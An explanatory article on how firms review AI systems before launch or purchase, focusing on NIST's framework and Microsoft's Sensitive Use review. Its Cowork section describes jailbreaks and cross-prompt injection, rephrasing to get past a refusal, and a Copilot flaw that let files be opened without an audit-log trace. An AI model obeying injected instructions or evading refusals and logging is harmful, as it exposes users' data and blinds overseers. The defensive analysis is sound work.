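# Corporate launch reviews and procurement questionnaires in the governance of AI

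## What launch reviews and vendor questionnaires are

A firm that ships or buys an AI system usually checks it before it reaches customers or employees. A launch review is an internal check that a product or feature must pass before release. A vendor questionnaire is a list of questions that a buyer requires a vendor to answer before or during a contract. Firms used both for ordinary software, mostly to check security and privacy, long before they bought AI, and many of today's AI checks are the old ones with questions added.

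The developer (EU law says "provider") builds the model or application. The vendor sells it, or sells a service that uses it. The deployer uses it in its own work or offers it to its own customers. One company can be all three. For example, a software firm may build a chatbot, sell it to banks and run it on its own help desk. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, set duties for particular uses of AI. For other uses, a firm largely decides for itself what to examine and who may refuse a launch or purchase.

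### How a large firm buys an AI system

Suppose an insurer's claims department wants to buy an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. The order and names of the steps vary between firms, but the process is roughly as follows.

The process begins when someone in the department, the business sponsor, fills in a request form stating what the tool does, what data it would access and whom its output would affect. At this point the sponsor's manager can refuse for lack of budget or need, and the IT department can refuse if it already pays for a similar tool.

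A governance or risk team then assigns a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny the system gets. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet describe tiering in detail in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, for which they interviewed seventeen leaders in 2025 at a global financial firm they call FinCo. Regional committees at FinCo reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals once a month, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones once a quarter. Another highly regulated organisation they studied gave full committee oversight only to its high tier. Middle-tier projects went ahead on platforms with preset controls, and low-tier teams proceeded on their own with approved tools. The people who assign the tier can reject a use that company policy forbids. More often they decide who will be able to reject the proposal later, which gives a sponsor some reason to understate what the tool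 does on the form.

Third-party risk management, the department that vets and monitors suppliers, now sends the vendor a questionnaire. For the insurer's assistant, it would typically ask where the vendor stores the emails, whether the vendor trains models on them, whose model the assistant uses, how the vendor tests for wrong or biased answers, and how soon it reports a breach. The vendor writes its own answers and may attach an attestation, a statement by the vendor or an outside auditor that certain controls exist or work. SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates are common examples. The risk analyst can hold up the purchase until the answers are good enough. The vendor can also refuse requests, and a very large one may send every buyer the same packet and decline to answer anything else.

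Security engineers look at how the tool connects to the firm's systems, what it can read and what actions it can take. Privacy lawyers look at the personal data. Either group can usually block the purchase or send it back. At FinCo, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams had each written their own criteria without coordination, so a sponsor had to satisfy each team separately.

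High-tier requests go to a committee of senior people from several departments. At the payments company Mastercard, a central team screens AI projects and passes anything potentially high-risk to an AI and Data Council, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair, according to a case study in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. Some committees only advise, while others can pause or halt a project, according to TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?*. The committee at BlackLine, an accounting-software company, makes the final decision on ethical and risk questions and can delay a deployment, require changes or stop it. A committee that approves a project also accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, or names an executive who accepts it.

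Procurement staff and lawyers then write the contract. The insurer might want a ban on training models on its customers' emails, prompt notice of breaches and a right to audit the vendor. It might also want a flow-down clause, which requires the vendor to impose the same duties on its own suppliers, such as the company whose model it resells. Lawyers on either side can refuse to sign. A small buyer may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms or go without the product.

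Once the assistant is running, a named owner monitors it. One healthcare organisation that van der Meulen and colleagues studied placed software between its staff and its language models to log every interaction, check outputs for invented content and filter out policy violations. On paper, the owner or the security team can switch a system off. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident.

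Renewal is the last point at which the sponsor, the procurement office or the risk team can say no to a tool. By then staff may depend on the tool, and the vendor may have changed its model or added features that nobody reviewed. The organisation with the three tiers addressed this by requiring a "look back", in which reviewers check after some months whether a project's risk level has changed.

FinCo had most of these processes, and they worked badly. A low-risk prototype that touched no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Employees needed sign-off from both the lawyers and a committee to use FinGPT, an internal tool that the firm had built for safe experiments. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and shadow AI (AI used inside an organisation without its approval or knowledge) spread more widely than before. The board ordered a redesign. This account comes from the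 leaders of a single firm, and corporate members fund the MIT centre that published the study. Managers may also remember reviews that delayed their projects better than reviews that caught faults. Still, six months is a long time for a low-risk prototype to wait, and a review offers no protection when employees bypass it.

### How a firm reviews a product of its own

A product the firm builds itself takes a shorter path because there is no vendor to question or purchase contract to negotiate. The product team describes what it is building, a governance team assigns a tier, security and privacy reviewers examine the design, someone tests the product, and an executive or committee approves the launch. Monitoring follows as before. Any reviewer can withhold approval, and the executive who owns the product can cancel or postpone it. Firms differ on whether that executive can overrule a reviewer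 on appeal.

Reviewers inside the developer can test a system and ask the engineers to change it, which gives them a large advantage over a buyer. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, lets any employee join its Purple Team, whose members attack AI systems to find weaknesses and also propose fixes. In its case study for IAPP, TELUS says it does this testing before releasing tools to all employees or to customers. A separate group of engineers, policy staff and risk staff meets monthly to assess new uses. A financial firm put a risk officer on its data-platform team from the first day, and van der Meulen and colleagues report that the team later passed a full-scale audit with no findings.

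The disadvantage of a launch review is that everyone involved works for the company that wants to launch. An employee who blocks a colleague's product costs their own employer revenue and has to keep working with that colleague, whereas a buyer's risk analyst loses little by turning down a vendor.

The two processes also overlap when a firm builds on another company's model, because it has both a product to launch and a supplier to vet. TELUS, for example, offers its staff models made by outside companies, hosts them on its own platform and relies partly on agreements with those companies to protect its data.

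### Four ways a check can change an AI system's behaviour

The simplest outcome is refusal. The insurer does not buy the assistant, or the product team does not release it, so no customer uses it.

Reviewers can also attach conditions that change a system's design. The insurer, for example, might require a person to approve every reply before it goes out. TechTarget describes the work of an oversight council at I-Gentic AI, a company that sells AI governance software. The council has delayed deployments whose documentation was too thin and demanded further bias and privacy tests. In some cases its reviews led to a narrower scope or added human oversight, so the system that went live differed from the one its builders proposed. All of these examples come from the company's cofounder, who has an obvious interest in the story.

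Limits on data and permissions restrict what the model can reach without changing the model itself. FinCo's internal tool blocked outbound internet traffic and masked personal information before it reached the model. For agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, these limits may be the most important of the four. An assistant that can read the claims database but not write to it cannot approve a payment, even if it malfunctions.

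Contract duties govern the vendor's future conduct, so of the four they depend most on what happens after the contract is signed. A ban on training with customer emails, for example, changes how the data is used only if the vendor complies and someone would notice if it did not.

An approval with none of these attached leaves the system exactly as it was. The file may be thick all the same.

### The NIST framework

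Many of these processes borrow from the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions.

- Govern covers the standing arrangements: policies, an inventory of AI systems, clear roles, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It includes policies for risks from third parties and contingency plans for when a high-risk outside system fails.
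- Map covers context. The organisation records what the system is for, where it will run, whom it may affect and which components come from others.
- Measure covers testing, before deployment and regularly afterwards. The organisation should show that the system's remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely. Independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, should take part.
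- Manage covers what the organisation does about the results.

The intake form and risk tier are part of mapping, the questionnaire and tests are part of measuring, and the committee's decision is part of managing. NIST includes two points at which an organisation can decide to stop. Mapping should yield enough knowledge for an initial "go/no-go decision". Then, under NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* that firms should stop using tools that evaluation shows to be untrustworthy.

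NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST states that the framework's actions are not a checklist, that users may choose among its categories, and that each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim to follow the framework without knowing which parts the vendor follows and how much risk it tolerates. Even so, in IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2023), 42% of respondents used the framework in the year of its release, and 25% used no framework.

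NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. It is now revising the framework itself. According to the notice at the head of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the revision is partly a response to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The category on workforce diversity in the govern function is an obvious candidate for removal. Firms that copied their review questions from the 2023 text will have to decide whether to keep those questions.

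Regulators of particular industries use similar steps. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has a framework for bank examiners with separate components for permitted use, risk classification, vendor risk and performance monitoring. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's term.

### How common the checks are

Estimates of how many organisations have an AI committee vary with who runs the survey and who answers it. In IAPP's 2025 report, 39% of organisations had one, including committees that discuss AI among other topics. More than 670 people in 45 countries responded, and IAPP wrote the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. About half of the organisations that already used AI for tasks such as data analysis or customer service had a committee, compared with 9% of those not using AI. Gartner (2024), a research and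 advisory firm, polled more than 1,800 executives and found that 55% of organisations had an "AI board". Both surveys date from the first half of 2024, so their figures are probably too low for today. According to an Ernst & Young analysis cited by TechTarget, the number of S&P 500 companies with a designated committee for AI oversight more than tripled during 2025.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has newer evidence on checks of the tools themselves. It found that 64% of organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% that review tools periodically and 24% that review them once. TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* notes that the Forum produced the report with the consultancy Accenture. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen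 cyber defences* puts the sample at 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders from 92 countries. People who answer a cybersecurity survey probably work at places that take security seriously. The question also covered only security, and a secure tool can still give wrong or discriminatory answers.

In a survey by AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk software, about one firm in three carried out no formal, AI-specific risk assessment of outside models or vendors, and only 25% had a fully implemented AI governance programme, FF News reported. Yet 92% of respondents were confident that they could see how third parties used AI, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program*, so some of the confident respondents must work at firms that carried out no such assessment. Schellman,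 an audit firm, reports that 36% of boards regularly discuss AI risk from vendors. These accounts give no sample size for either company's figures, and both companies sell a remedy for the gap they describe, so the figures are rough indications at best.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) tried to grade the quality of organisations' responsible AI practices as well as count them. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 and scored their practices on a four-level scale. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 the year before. Organisations that had given a specific function clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. The respondents had responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, so many were in effect rating their own work.

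These surveys suggest that by early 2026 a majority of larger organisations checked AI tools in some way before using them, though many did not. None of the surveys measured how often a check led to a refusal or a change.

### Two readings of internal checks

Scholars of corporate compliance have argued for decades over what such procedures achieve, and two lines of work offer opposite expectations for AI.

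Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed corporate chief privacy officers for the article *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) and the book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). The officers described work that went well beyond America's patchy privacy statutes, such as building privacy into products at the design stage and arguing from what customers would expect. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that vague law helped. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without specifying in advance which practices counted, and state laws required companies to disclose data breaches. Privacy became a reputational risk that companies could not remove by following a checklist, which gave the officers standing with their executives and room to interpret. On this reading, a capable reviewer with access to senior executives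 can achieve more than the law requires.

*Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, argues that American employers answered vague anti-discrimination statutes with policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Judges gradually came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity because regulated organisations end up determining what the law means. Ari Waldman applied the argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021), where the symbols of compliance are impact assessments, training sessions and paper trails. On this reading, an AI committee mainly produces documents, and the danger is that a court or regulator will accept them as evidence of compliance.

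Both sides agree that vague law leaves companies to work out what it requires, but they disagree about who does this work and for whose benefit. Privacy is part of AI governance as well as an analogy for it, because many AI reviewers are privacy staff. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* found that the privacy department and the legal and compliance department were equally likely to have primary responsibility for AI governance, at 22% each. In an earlier survey, reported in IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, more than half of those designing AI governance were building on privacy programmes.

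IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* found that the leading motives for governance work were reputation, at 87%, and consumer expectations, at 79%. Both fit Bamberger and Mulligan's account, but these survey answers do not settle the matter, because a company can also protect its reputation with a committee that never stops anything, which the cofounder of I-Gentic AI calls "ethics theater". Better evidence would be a record of systems that reviewers refused or altered when no law required it, or a case in which a regulator examined the paperwork and found no real review behind it.

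### Five yardsticks

Checks in a bank, a hospital and a city government look quite different, and five yardsticks make them comparable.

Reach is the share of AI systems and uses that go through the check. A strict review of purchased software has poor reach if employees can open a chatbot in a browser, or if a vendor can switch on an AI feature in a product the firm approved years ago.

Some launch reviews and vendor questionnaires cover only security and privacy, while others also cover accuracy, discrimination, the actions an agent may take, and harm to people who are neither the firm's customers nor its staff.

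The evidence required ranges from the vendor's unsupported statements, through documents and an outside auditor's attestation, to tests that the reviewers run on the system in the setting where it will be used. Many firms would struggle to provide the stronger kinds of evidence. For its 2026 AI Impact Survey Report, the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders, and 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days.

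Sanction covers what happens when a system fails the check or a vendor gives a false answer, and who can impose that consequence. There may be a penalty, such as a blocked launch, a terminated contract, or a fine from a regulator, or there may be none.

Visibility to outsiders is how much a customer, a job applicant, a journalist or a regulator can find out about the check and its result. Most firms keep their reviews private, and what they do publish is uneven. In 2025, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, examined AI disclosures from 50 of the world's largest companies and found significant gaps in their quality and consistency (*Enterprise AI*).

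## Microsoft's review of sensitive AI uses

Microsoft has had a special review for high-risk uses of AI since 2019 and publishes an account of it every year. The latest and fullest is the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published on 1 September 2026. Because Microsoft writes these accounts itself, they are good evidence of what its rules are but weaker evidence of how well the rules work.

The review grew out of a 2017 proposal by a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics. The group drafted criteria for deciding which AI applications were "sensitive". *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide* (2018), a page on the website of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, describes a special committee that would examine those applications before deployment and could hold them back. In 2019 Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible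 AI Standard, its internal rules for teams that build AI. It published a second version in 2022, and over the past year more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to rewrite it.

The new Standard has a Developer Chapter, for AI that Microsoft builds, and a Deployer Chapter, for AI applications that it gets from other companies. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application. Others apply only in particular scenarios, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations, so the company can update them without rewriting the rest. The process follows the steps of the NIST framework and adds a release decision.

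### What sends a product to review

A product team starts by answering a few factual questions about what it is building. Software then routes the team to the requirements that fit its level of risk. (Meta has also automated much of its risk review.) The team must report the product for a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides which patients get care first would
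- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places could

The test includes foreseeable misuse, so a team cannot avoid review by citing good intentions. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing with the OECD, also lists as examples software that decides the order in which courts hear cases and tools that could generate disinformation if they had no guardrails.

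The review covers more than these criteria suggest. Microsoft says that Copilot Cowork, an office agent, qualified because of its "agentic capabilities", and that an earlier product, Copilot Voice, warranted extra review because voice and audio brought new risks. Neither product obviously threatens life opportunities, bodily safety or human rights. Reviewers may interpret the criteria broadly, or they may have further triggers that Microsoft does not list. Either way, an outsider would have trouble predicting which products get a close look.

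A Restricted Use is a more serious category. The Office of Responsible AI, the central team that runs the programme, defines these uses and updates them periodically. Microsoft describes them as subject to specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment. The 2022 Standard told teams to document a Restricted Use and follow the requirements for it, so at least some of the restrictions were conditions rather than bans. The new Deployer Chapter bars any deployment in a restricted category.

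The company's 2026 report neither defines the term nor lists the categories. The best-documented categories copy the EU AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring, which took effect in February 2025. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains how the company prepared for the bans. Microsoft created new Restricted Uses to match them, surveyed its engineering teams to find existing products that might break them, and kept the survey questions in the software that teams use for new products. It also changed its code of conduct for business customers to forbid social scoring.

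Microsoft's criteria for Sensitive Uses are only loosely connected to the EU AI Act, since they predate it and also apply to products not offered in Europe. Many Sensitive Uses would still count as high-risk under the Act, and Microsoft treats the review as an early sign that a product may fall into a regulated category.

### Who reviews, who decides and what they write down

The Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, part of the Office of Responsible AI, handles the cases. Its members include engineers, security specialists, social scientists and lawyers. They can take difficult questions to a Sensitive Uses Panel of colleagues who know about human rights, privacy or security. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, tests the products designated high-risk, attacking them to find weaknesses. Product teams generally test the others themselves.

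A review produces a set of requirements for the product, which Microsoft says often go beyond the Standard. Who can refuse a launch is much less clear. In the 2026 report, Microsoft says that "assessment teams" checked the test results for its image models at every release checkpoint, but it names no person or committee with the final say. In an older training page, Microsoft gives that role to its Senior Leadership Team for the most sensitive, novel and significant matters. The Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, holds oversight meetings quarterly, too seldom to rule on several hundred cases a year. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers of an ordinary Sensitive Use can stop a launch themselves or whether an executive can overrule them.

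The main record under the 2022 Standard is the Impact Assessment. In it, the product team describes the system and documents how it meets each of the Standard's goals, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*. Teams also had to check their systems against the definitions of Sensitive and Restricted Uses at least once a year, which matters because products change after launch. Microsoft's internal software now collects risk assessments, attack tests, measurements and incident reports for managers to follow. Since January 2026, the company has published 20 "cards" describing the capabilities and limits of particular applications and platforms.

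The people who want to ship the product write much of this record, so a reviewer depends on their candour until someone independent tests the product.

### How many products go through

From July 2025 to June 2026, the Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the cases involved agents or other autonomous features. A summary page in the source report applies this figure to generative AI releases in general, but the detailed section applies it to Sensitive Uses cases and is probably right. Nearly 30% of the cases were custom systems that Microsoft built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those systems were for healthcare and the life sciences.

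In the same twelve months, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten per working day. The two totals probably overlap, since a product such as Cowork seems to belong in both.

Ordinary reviews have grown much faster than sensitive ones. Generative AI cases have almost doubled from just over 1,300 in 2024, while Sensitive Use cases have risen by about 14% from 396. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Although one operation may cover several features, this independent team can have tested only a small share of what Microsoft released. Most launches rely on the product team's own tests, the central measurement tools and the automatic routing. A team that answers the opening questions wrongly could face lighter requirements than it should, and Microsoft does not report how often its quality control catches such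 mistakes.

Release testing led Microsoft to change the safety filters on its image generator, MAI-Image-1. The developers first ran the model without any filters and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. They added filters for requests and for finished images, tested again, and added more detectors for the borderline cases that still got through. A separate child safety check found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. Microsoft gives no error rates, but it does describe a specific fault, how the team responded and the drawback of that response.

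### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork works inside Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office software. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork carries it out, for example by sending an email with an attachment or rearranging a calendar.

The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified the main risks. Users might "jailbreak" the agent, which means tricking it into ignoring its safety rules. The agent might produce harmful content or make mistakes. It might also follow instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, such as a web page, which is called a cross-prompt injection attack. An agent that can both read a stranger's text and send a company's files is an attractive target for such attacks.

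The developers ran custom tests on these risks and then added to the safeguards already in Microsoft 365. The most important safeguard is that Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes any content, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission.

That exception covers a lot of ordinary work. Suppose a manager asks Cowork to summarise a project and email the summary to a client. Under the rule as Microsoft describes it, Cowork may send the email without showing it to the manager first, because the manager has already requested it. Any error in the summary would then reach the client. If the manager had asked only for a summary, Cowork would have to check before sending it to anyone. The rule protects users well against actions they never requested, including many that an attacker might plant. It offers less protection against requested actions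 that Cowork performs badly, and little to users who approve every request out of habit.

Cowork also has no permissions beyond the user's own. This limit is firm, but its value depends on how carefully the customer has set those permissions. If a company has left its salary files open to all staff, an agent could make them much easier to find. As further safeguards, Cowork is instructed to treat outside data with caution, warn the user of suspected injection attempts and mark its output as AI-assisted.

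Cowork will also refuse to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. Microsoft does not explain who asked for this limit, but it keeps the agent from evaluating workers for employers, a use that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. However, a refusal is easier to get around than a permission. A manager could ask which team members missed the most deadlines and then judge their performance from the answer. Microsoft has not published figures on how often Cowork still refuses when users rephrase the question.

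The evidence on the other risks is just as thin. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" without saying higher than what, or by how much. In the 2025 report, by contrast, it disclosed that one of its small models, Phi-4 Multimodal, guessed sensitive facts about speakers from their voices in 27% of test prompts, and that a standing instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. Microsoft gives no such figures for Cowork, an agent that can send email from a user's account, so readers can't judge whether its safeguards work.

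Cowork reached customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Microsoft says the gap of about three months let it collect feedback and check that the safeguards worked in real use. It does not describe any problems early users found or any changes that followed.

### Copilot Health

Copilot Health is a separate space within Microsoft's consumer chatbot where people can ask medical questions and add their health records and readings from wearable devices. Microsoft already counts more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including Bing.

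The product went through a Sensitive Use review because health information is sensitive. The Office of Responsible AI and the product team focused on two ways an answer could go wrong. It might rely on a poor source, such as an unknown person's blog, or it might be correct in general but wrong for a user who left out something important. Microsoft's example is a user with a sore calf who does not mention a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain is usually a strain, but after a long flight it can be a sign of a blood clot, which needs urgent treatment.

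The team added visible features to address both risks. To improve the chatbot's sources, it applied a credibility framework from the US National Academy of Medicine, which helps the system put reliable health information first. For more than 500 common conditions and treatments, the chatbot also shows answer cards written by Harvard Health, the publishing arm of Harvard Medical School. To fill in missing facts, the chatbot asks follow-up questions, with the user's consent, such as how long a symptom has lasted and how bad it is. If a user reports a sore calf, it should therefore ask for details first, where an ordinary chatbot might answer immediately.

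More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team also ran large automated tests that clinicians helped design, and had testers try to provoke failures. Such testing provides far stronger evidence than a form the developers fill in themselves. But Microsoft does not disclose the results in this report, including how often the clinicians found an answer unsafe or how often the system asked the right question in cases like the sore calf.

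In May 2026 Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States, the population it had studied in its user research. This limit meant that Microsoft did not rely on tests with American adults to justify offering the product to teenagers or to people in other countries.

Both risks that Microsoft discusses concern the quality of the answers. Microsoft calls the product secure but does not explain what the reviewers required for the medical records that people upload.

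Smart Impression, an earlier medical product that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report, suggests what fuller reporting could look like. After its Sensitive Use review, the feature ran only when a radiologist called on it, and no draft could enter a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. In its filing with the OECD, Microsoft said that by the end of the public preview radiologists accepted half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Acceptance does not prove accuracy, since a tired radiologist may approve a bad draft. But the figures do show that radiologists often found something to correct, which is a good reason to require their approval.

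The safeguards in both Cowork and Copilot Health match the risks that the reviewers identified, so the review plausibly shaped the products. It is harder to tell how much, because a competent team building a medical chatbot might well have chosen good sources and follow-up questions without any review. Settling the question would require Microsoft to publish what each team first proposed and what the reviewers then required.

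### The Deployer Chapter

Microsoft also buys a lot of software, but until this year its Standard had no chapter for AI applications made by others. The new Deployer Chapter applies when the company gives a third-party AI application to its own employees or offers one to outside users through its websites and products. It is separate from the security and privacy terms that Microsoft sets for its suppliers.

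The first of the chapter's four objectives is to assess the underlying application. The team checks whether the planned use is Sensitive or Restricted and reads the developer's documents on what the application is for, where it fails and how people might misuse it. The team may also look at how the application labels AI-generated content, how it handles conversations about self-harm and whether a person can oversee it. Once there is a plan, the team enters the intended uses, the setting and the known limitations in an internal AI asset registry. The registry lets Microsoft look up where it uses a product if the vendor announces a serious flaw.

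Next, to deploy the application in a trustworthy way, the team must consider what could go wrong in this particular use, estimate how likely and how harmful each problem would be, and add safeguards. It then records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. People who supervise the application need training and a way to override or halt it.

The third objective is to detect and respond to problems through monitoring, user feedback and a written incident plan. Where possible, the team works with the developer on fixes. The last objective is to tell users what the application is for, what its limits are and what safeguards it has.

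These duties are sensible, and the record of residual risk is probably the most valuable. If a deployment later goes wrong, the record shows whether the team foresaw the danger and why it accepted the risk. But Microsoft does not say who signs the record, or how much residual risk is too much. A team that wants the tool could both describe the risk and justify taking it. Much of the assessment also begins with documents that the developer wrote.

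The report gives no example of Microsoft applying the chapter. Its four case studies of AI in use at Microsoft all concern the company's own technology, which Microsoft acknowledges falls under the Developer Chapter. They cover GitHub Copilot for programmers, an assistant for the human resources department, a sales and support agent on Microsoft's websites, and a tool that answers questions about software licences. Some of the controls they describe are real. Engineers limit which models may work on more sensitive code, and the teams behind the website agent halt deployment if it fails automated tests of safety and accuracy. But the report does not show how Microsoft handles the harder case of an outside vendor that will not answer questions.

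### How often Microsoft refuses

Microsoft does not disclose how many of the 450 reviews ended in refusal, or how many teams withdrew a proposal, postponed a launch or had to redesign a product. It later released both Cowork and Copilot Health.

There is some evidence that Microsoft refuses some sensitive uses. In 2023 the company said that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older case in which an employee submitted three proposed uses of face recognition. One would have checked drivers' identities at traffic stops, and the others would have identified prisoners at check-in and as they moved around a prison. This seems to be the same case, or a very similar one, that Reuters reported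 in April 2019. Brad Smith had told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft turned down a Californian law-enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Smith said officers using the system would have stopped innocent women and people from minorities too often, because its developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men. The company did agree to supply a prison because it judged the setting to be limited enough, and a good review should draw this kind of distinction between uses.

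Other reviews have led Microsoft to limit a product without stopping it. Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost exactly like a real person. After a Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft restricted which customers could use it. In 2022 the company also retired the face-analysis features that claimed to infer emotions, gender and age, as part of aligning the service with the Standard.

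These examples are several years old, from a time when the programme handled far fewer cases and much of the concern was about selling face recognition to the police. Microsoft has published nothing that shows whether the reviewers are as willing to refuse a flagship office product in 2026.

A count of refusals would be easy to misread. If a reviewer talks a team out of a bad idea in the first meeting, there is no refusal to count, and a low number could mean either that the reviewers are weak or that teams have learned what to propose. Microsoft made a similar point about its case totals in its filing with the OECD, saying that it did not view a growing number of cases as a sign of success in itself. The public knows how busy the reviewers are but very little about how strict they are. Microsoft could give a fuller picture by reporting withdrawals, delays and required changes alongside refusals,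 and its case-tracking software presumably holds much of the data it would need.

### Problems that outsiders found first

Microsoft has described a flaw in Copilot that its reviews may have missed. External researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the expected trace in the audit log, which business customers use to see who has done what in Microsoft 365. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate logging system, found no evidence that the flaw had harmed customers, and fixed it. By then, according to Microsoft's 2025 report, product teams had completed all the required privacy and security reviews of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and an outside auditor had certified it to ISO 42001 early that year. Either the flaw got past these checks or a later update introduced it.

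The best-known case is Recall, an older one that the 2026 report does not mention. Microsoft announced this Windows feature on 20 May 2024. It took pictures of the user's screen every few seconds so the user could later search for anything that had appeared there. The company planned to release a preview on a new line of PCs on 18 June, with Recall on by default. Recall kept the pictures on the computer without sending them to Microsoft. But Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, showed that it stored the text from the screen in an unencrypted database, which malicious software running on the user's account could copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that extracted the data automatically. Britain's privacy regulator began asking questions within days of the announcement.

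On 7 June, Microsoft changed the design so that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to confirm their identity with a face, fingerprint or PIN to see the stored pictures, and the database would be encrypted. Six days later the company postponed the preview. Volunteer testers did not get Recall until November 2024, and general release came in April 2025. By then the software also tried to filter out passwords and card numbers.

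A launch review should achieve all of this, but outsiders brought it about in less than a month. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its own reviewers missed the problem or raised the same objections and were overruled, and neither possibility is reassuring. Only weeks before the announcement, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. In Microsoft's favour, it had not yet released the feature to the public, and it gave up a prominent part of a product launch to fix the feature.

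In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after an earlier review, the company had said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it opened a second inquiry with help from the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith told employees that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

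Mass surveillance fits the human-rights criterion for a Sensitive Use almost exactly. But the review looks at products and custom systems before release, and cloud storage is an ordinary product that customers can use for almost any purpose after release. Microsoft also promises not to look at what its customers store, and Smith said the inquiry kept that promise by relying on the company's own business records. That left the contract's ban on mass surveillance, which Microsoft could enforce only after it had reason to believe that a customer was breaking it, and in this case the reason came from journalists.

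## Meta's automated risk review

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, must review every new or changed product under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. This gives it less freedom than Microsoft, which designed its own review and can redesign it at any time. The order concerns personal data, but Meta has since widened the process to cover safety and security, and AI now does much of the reviewing.

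### What the FTC ordered

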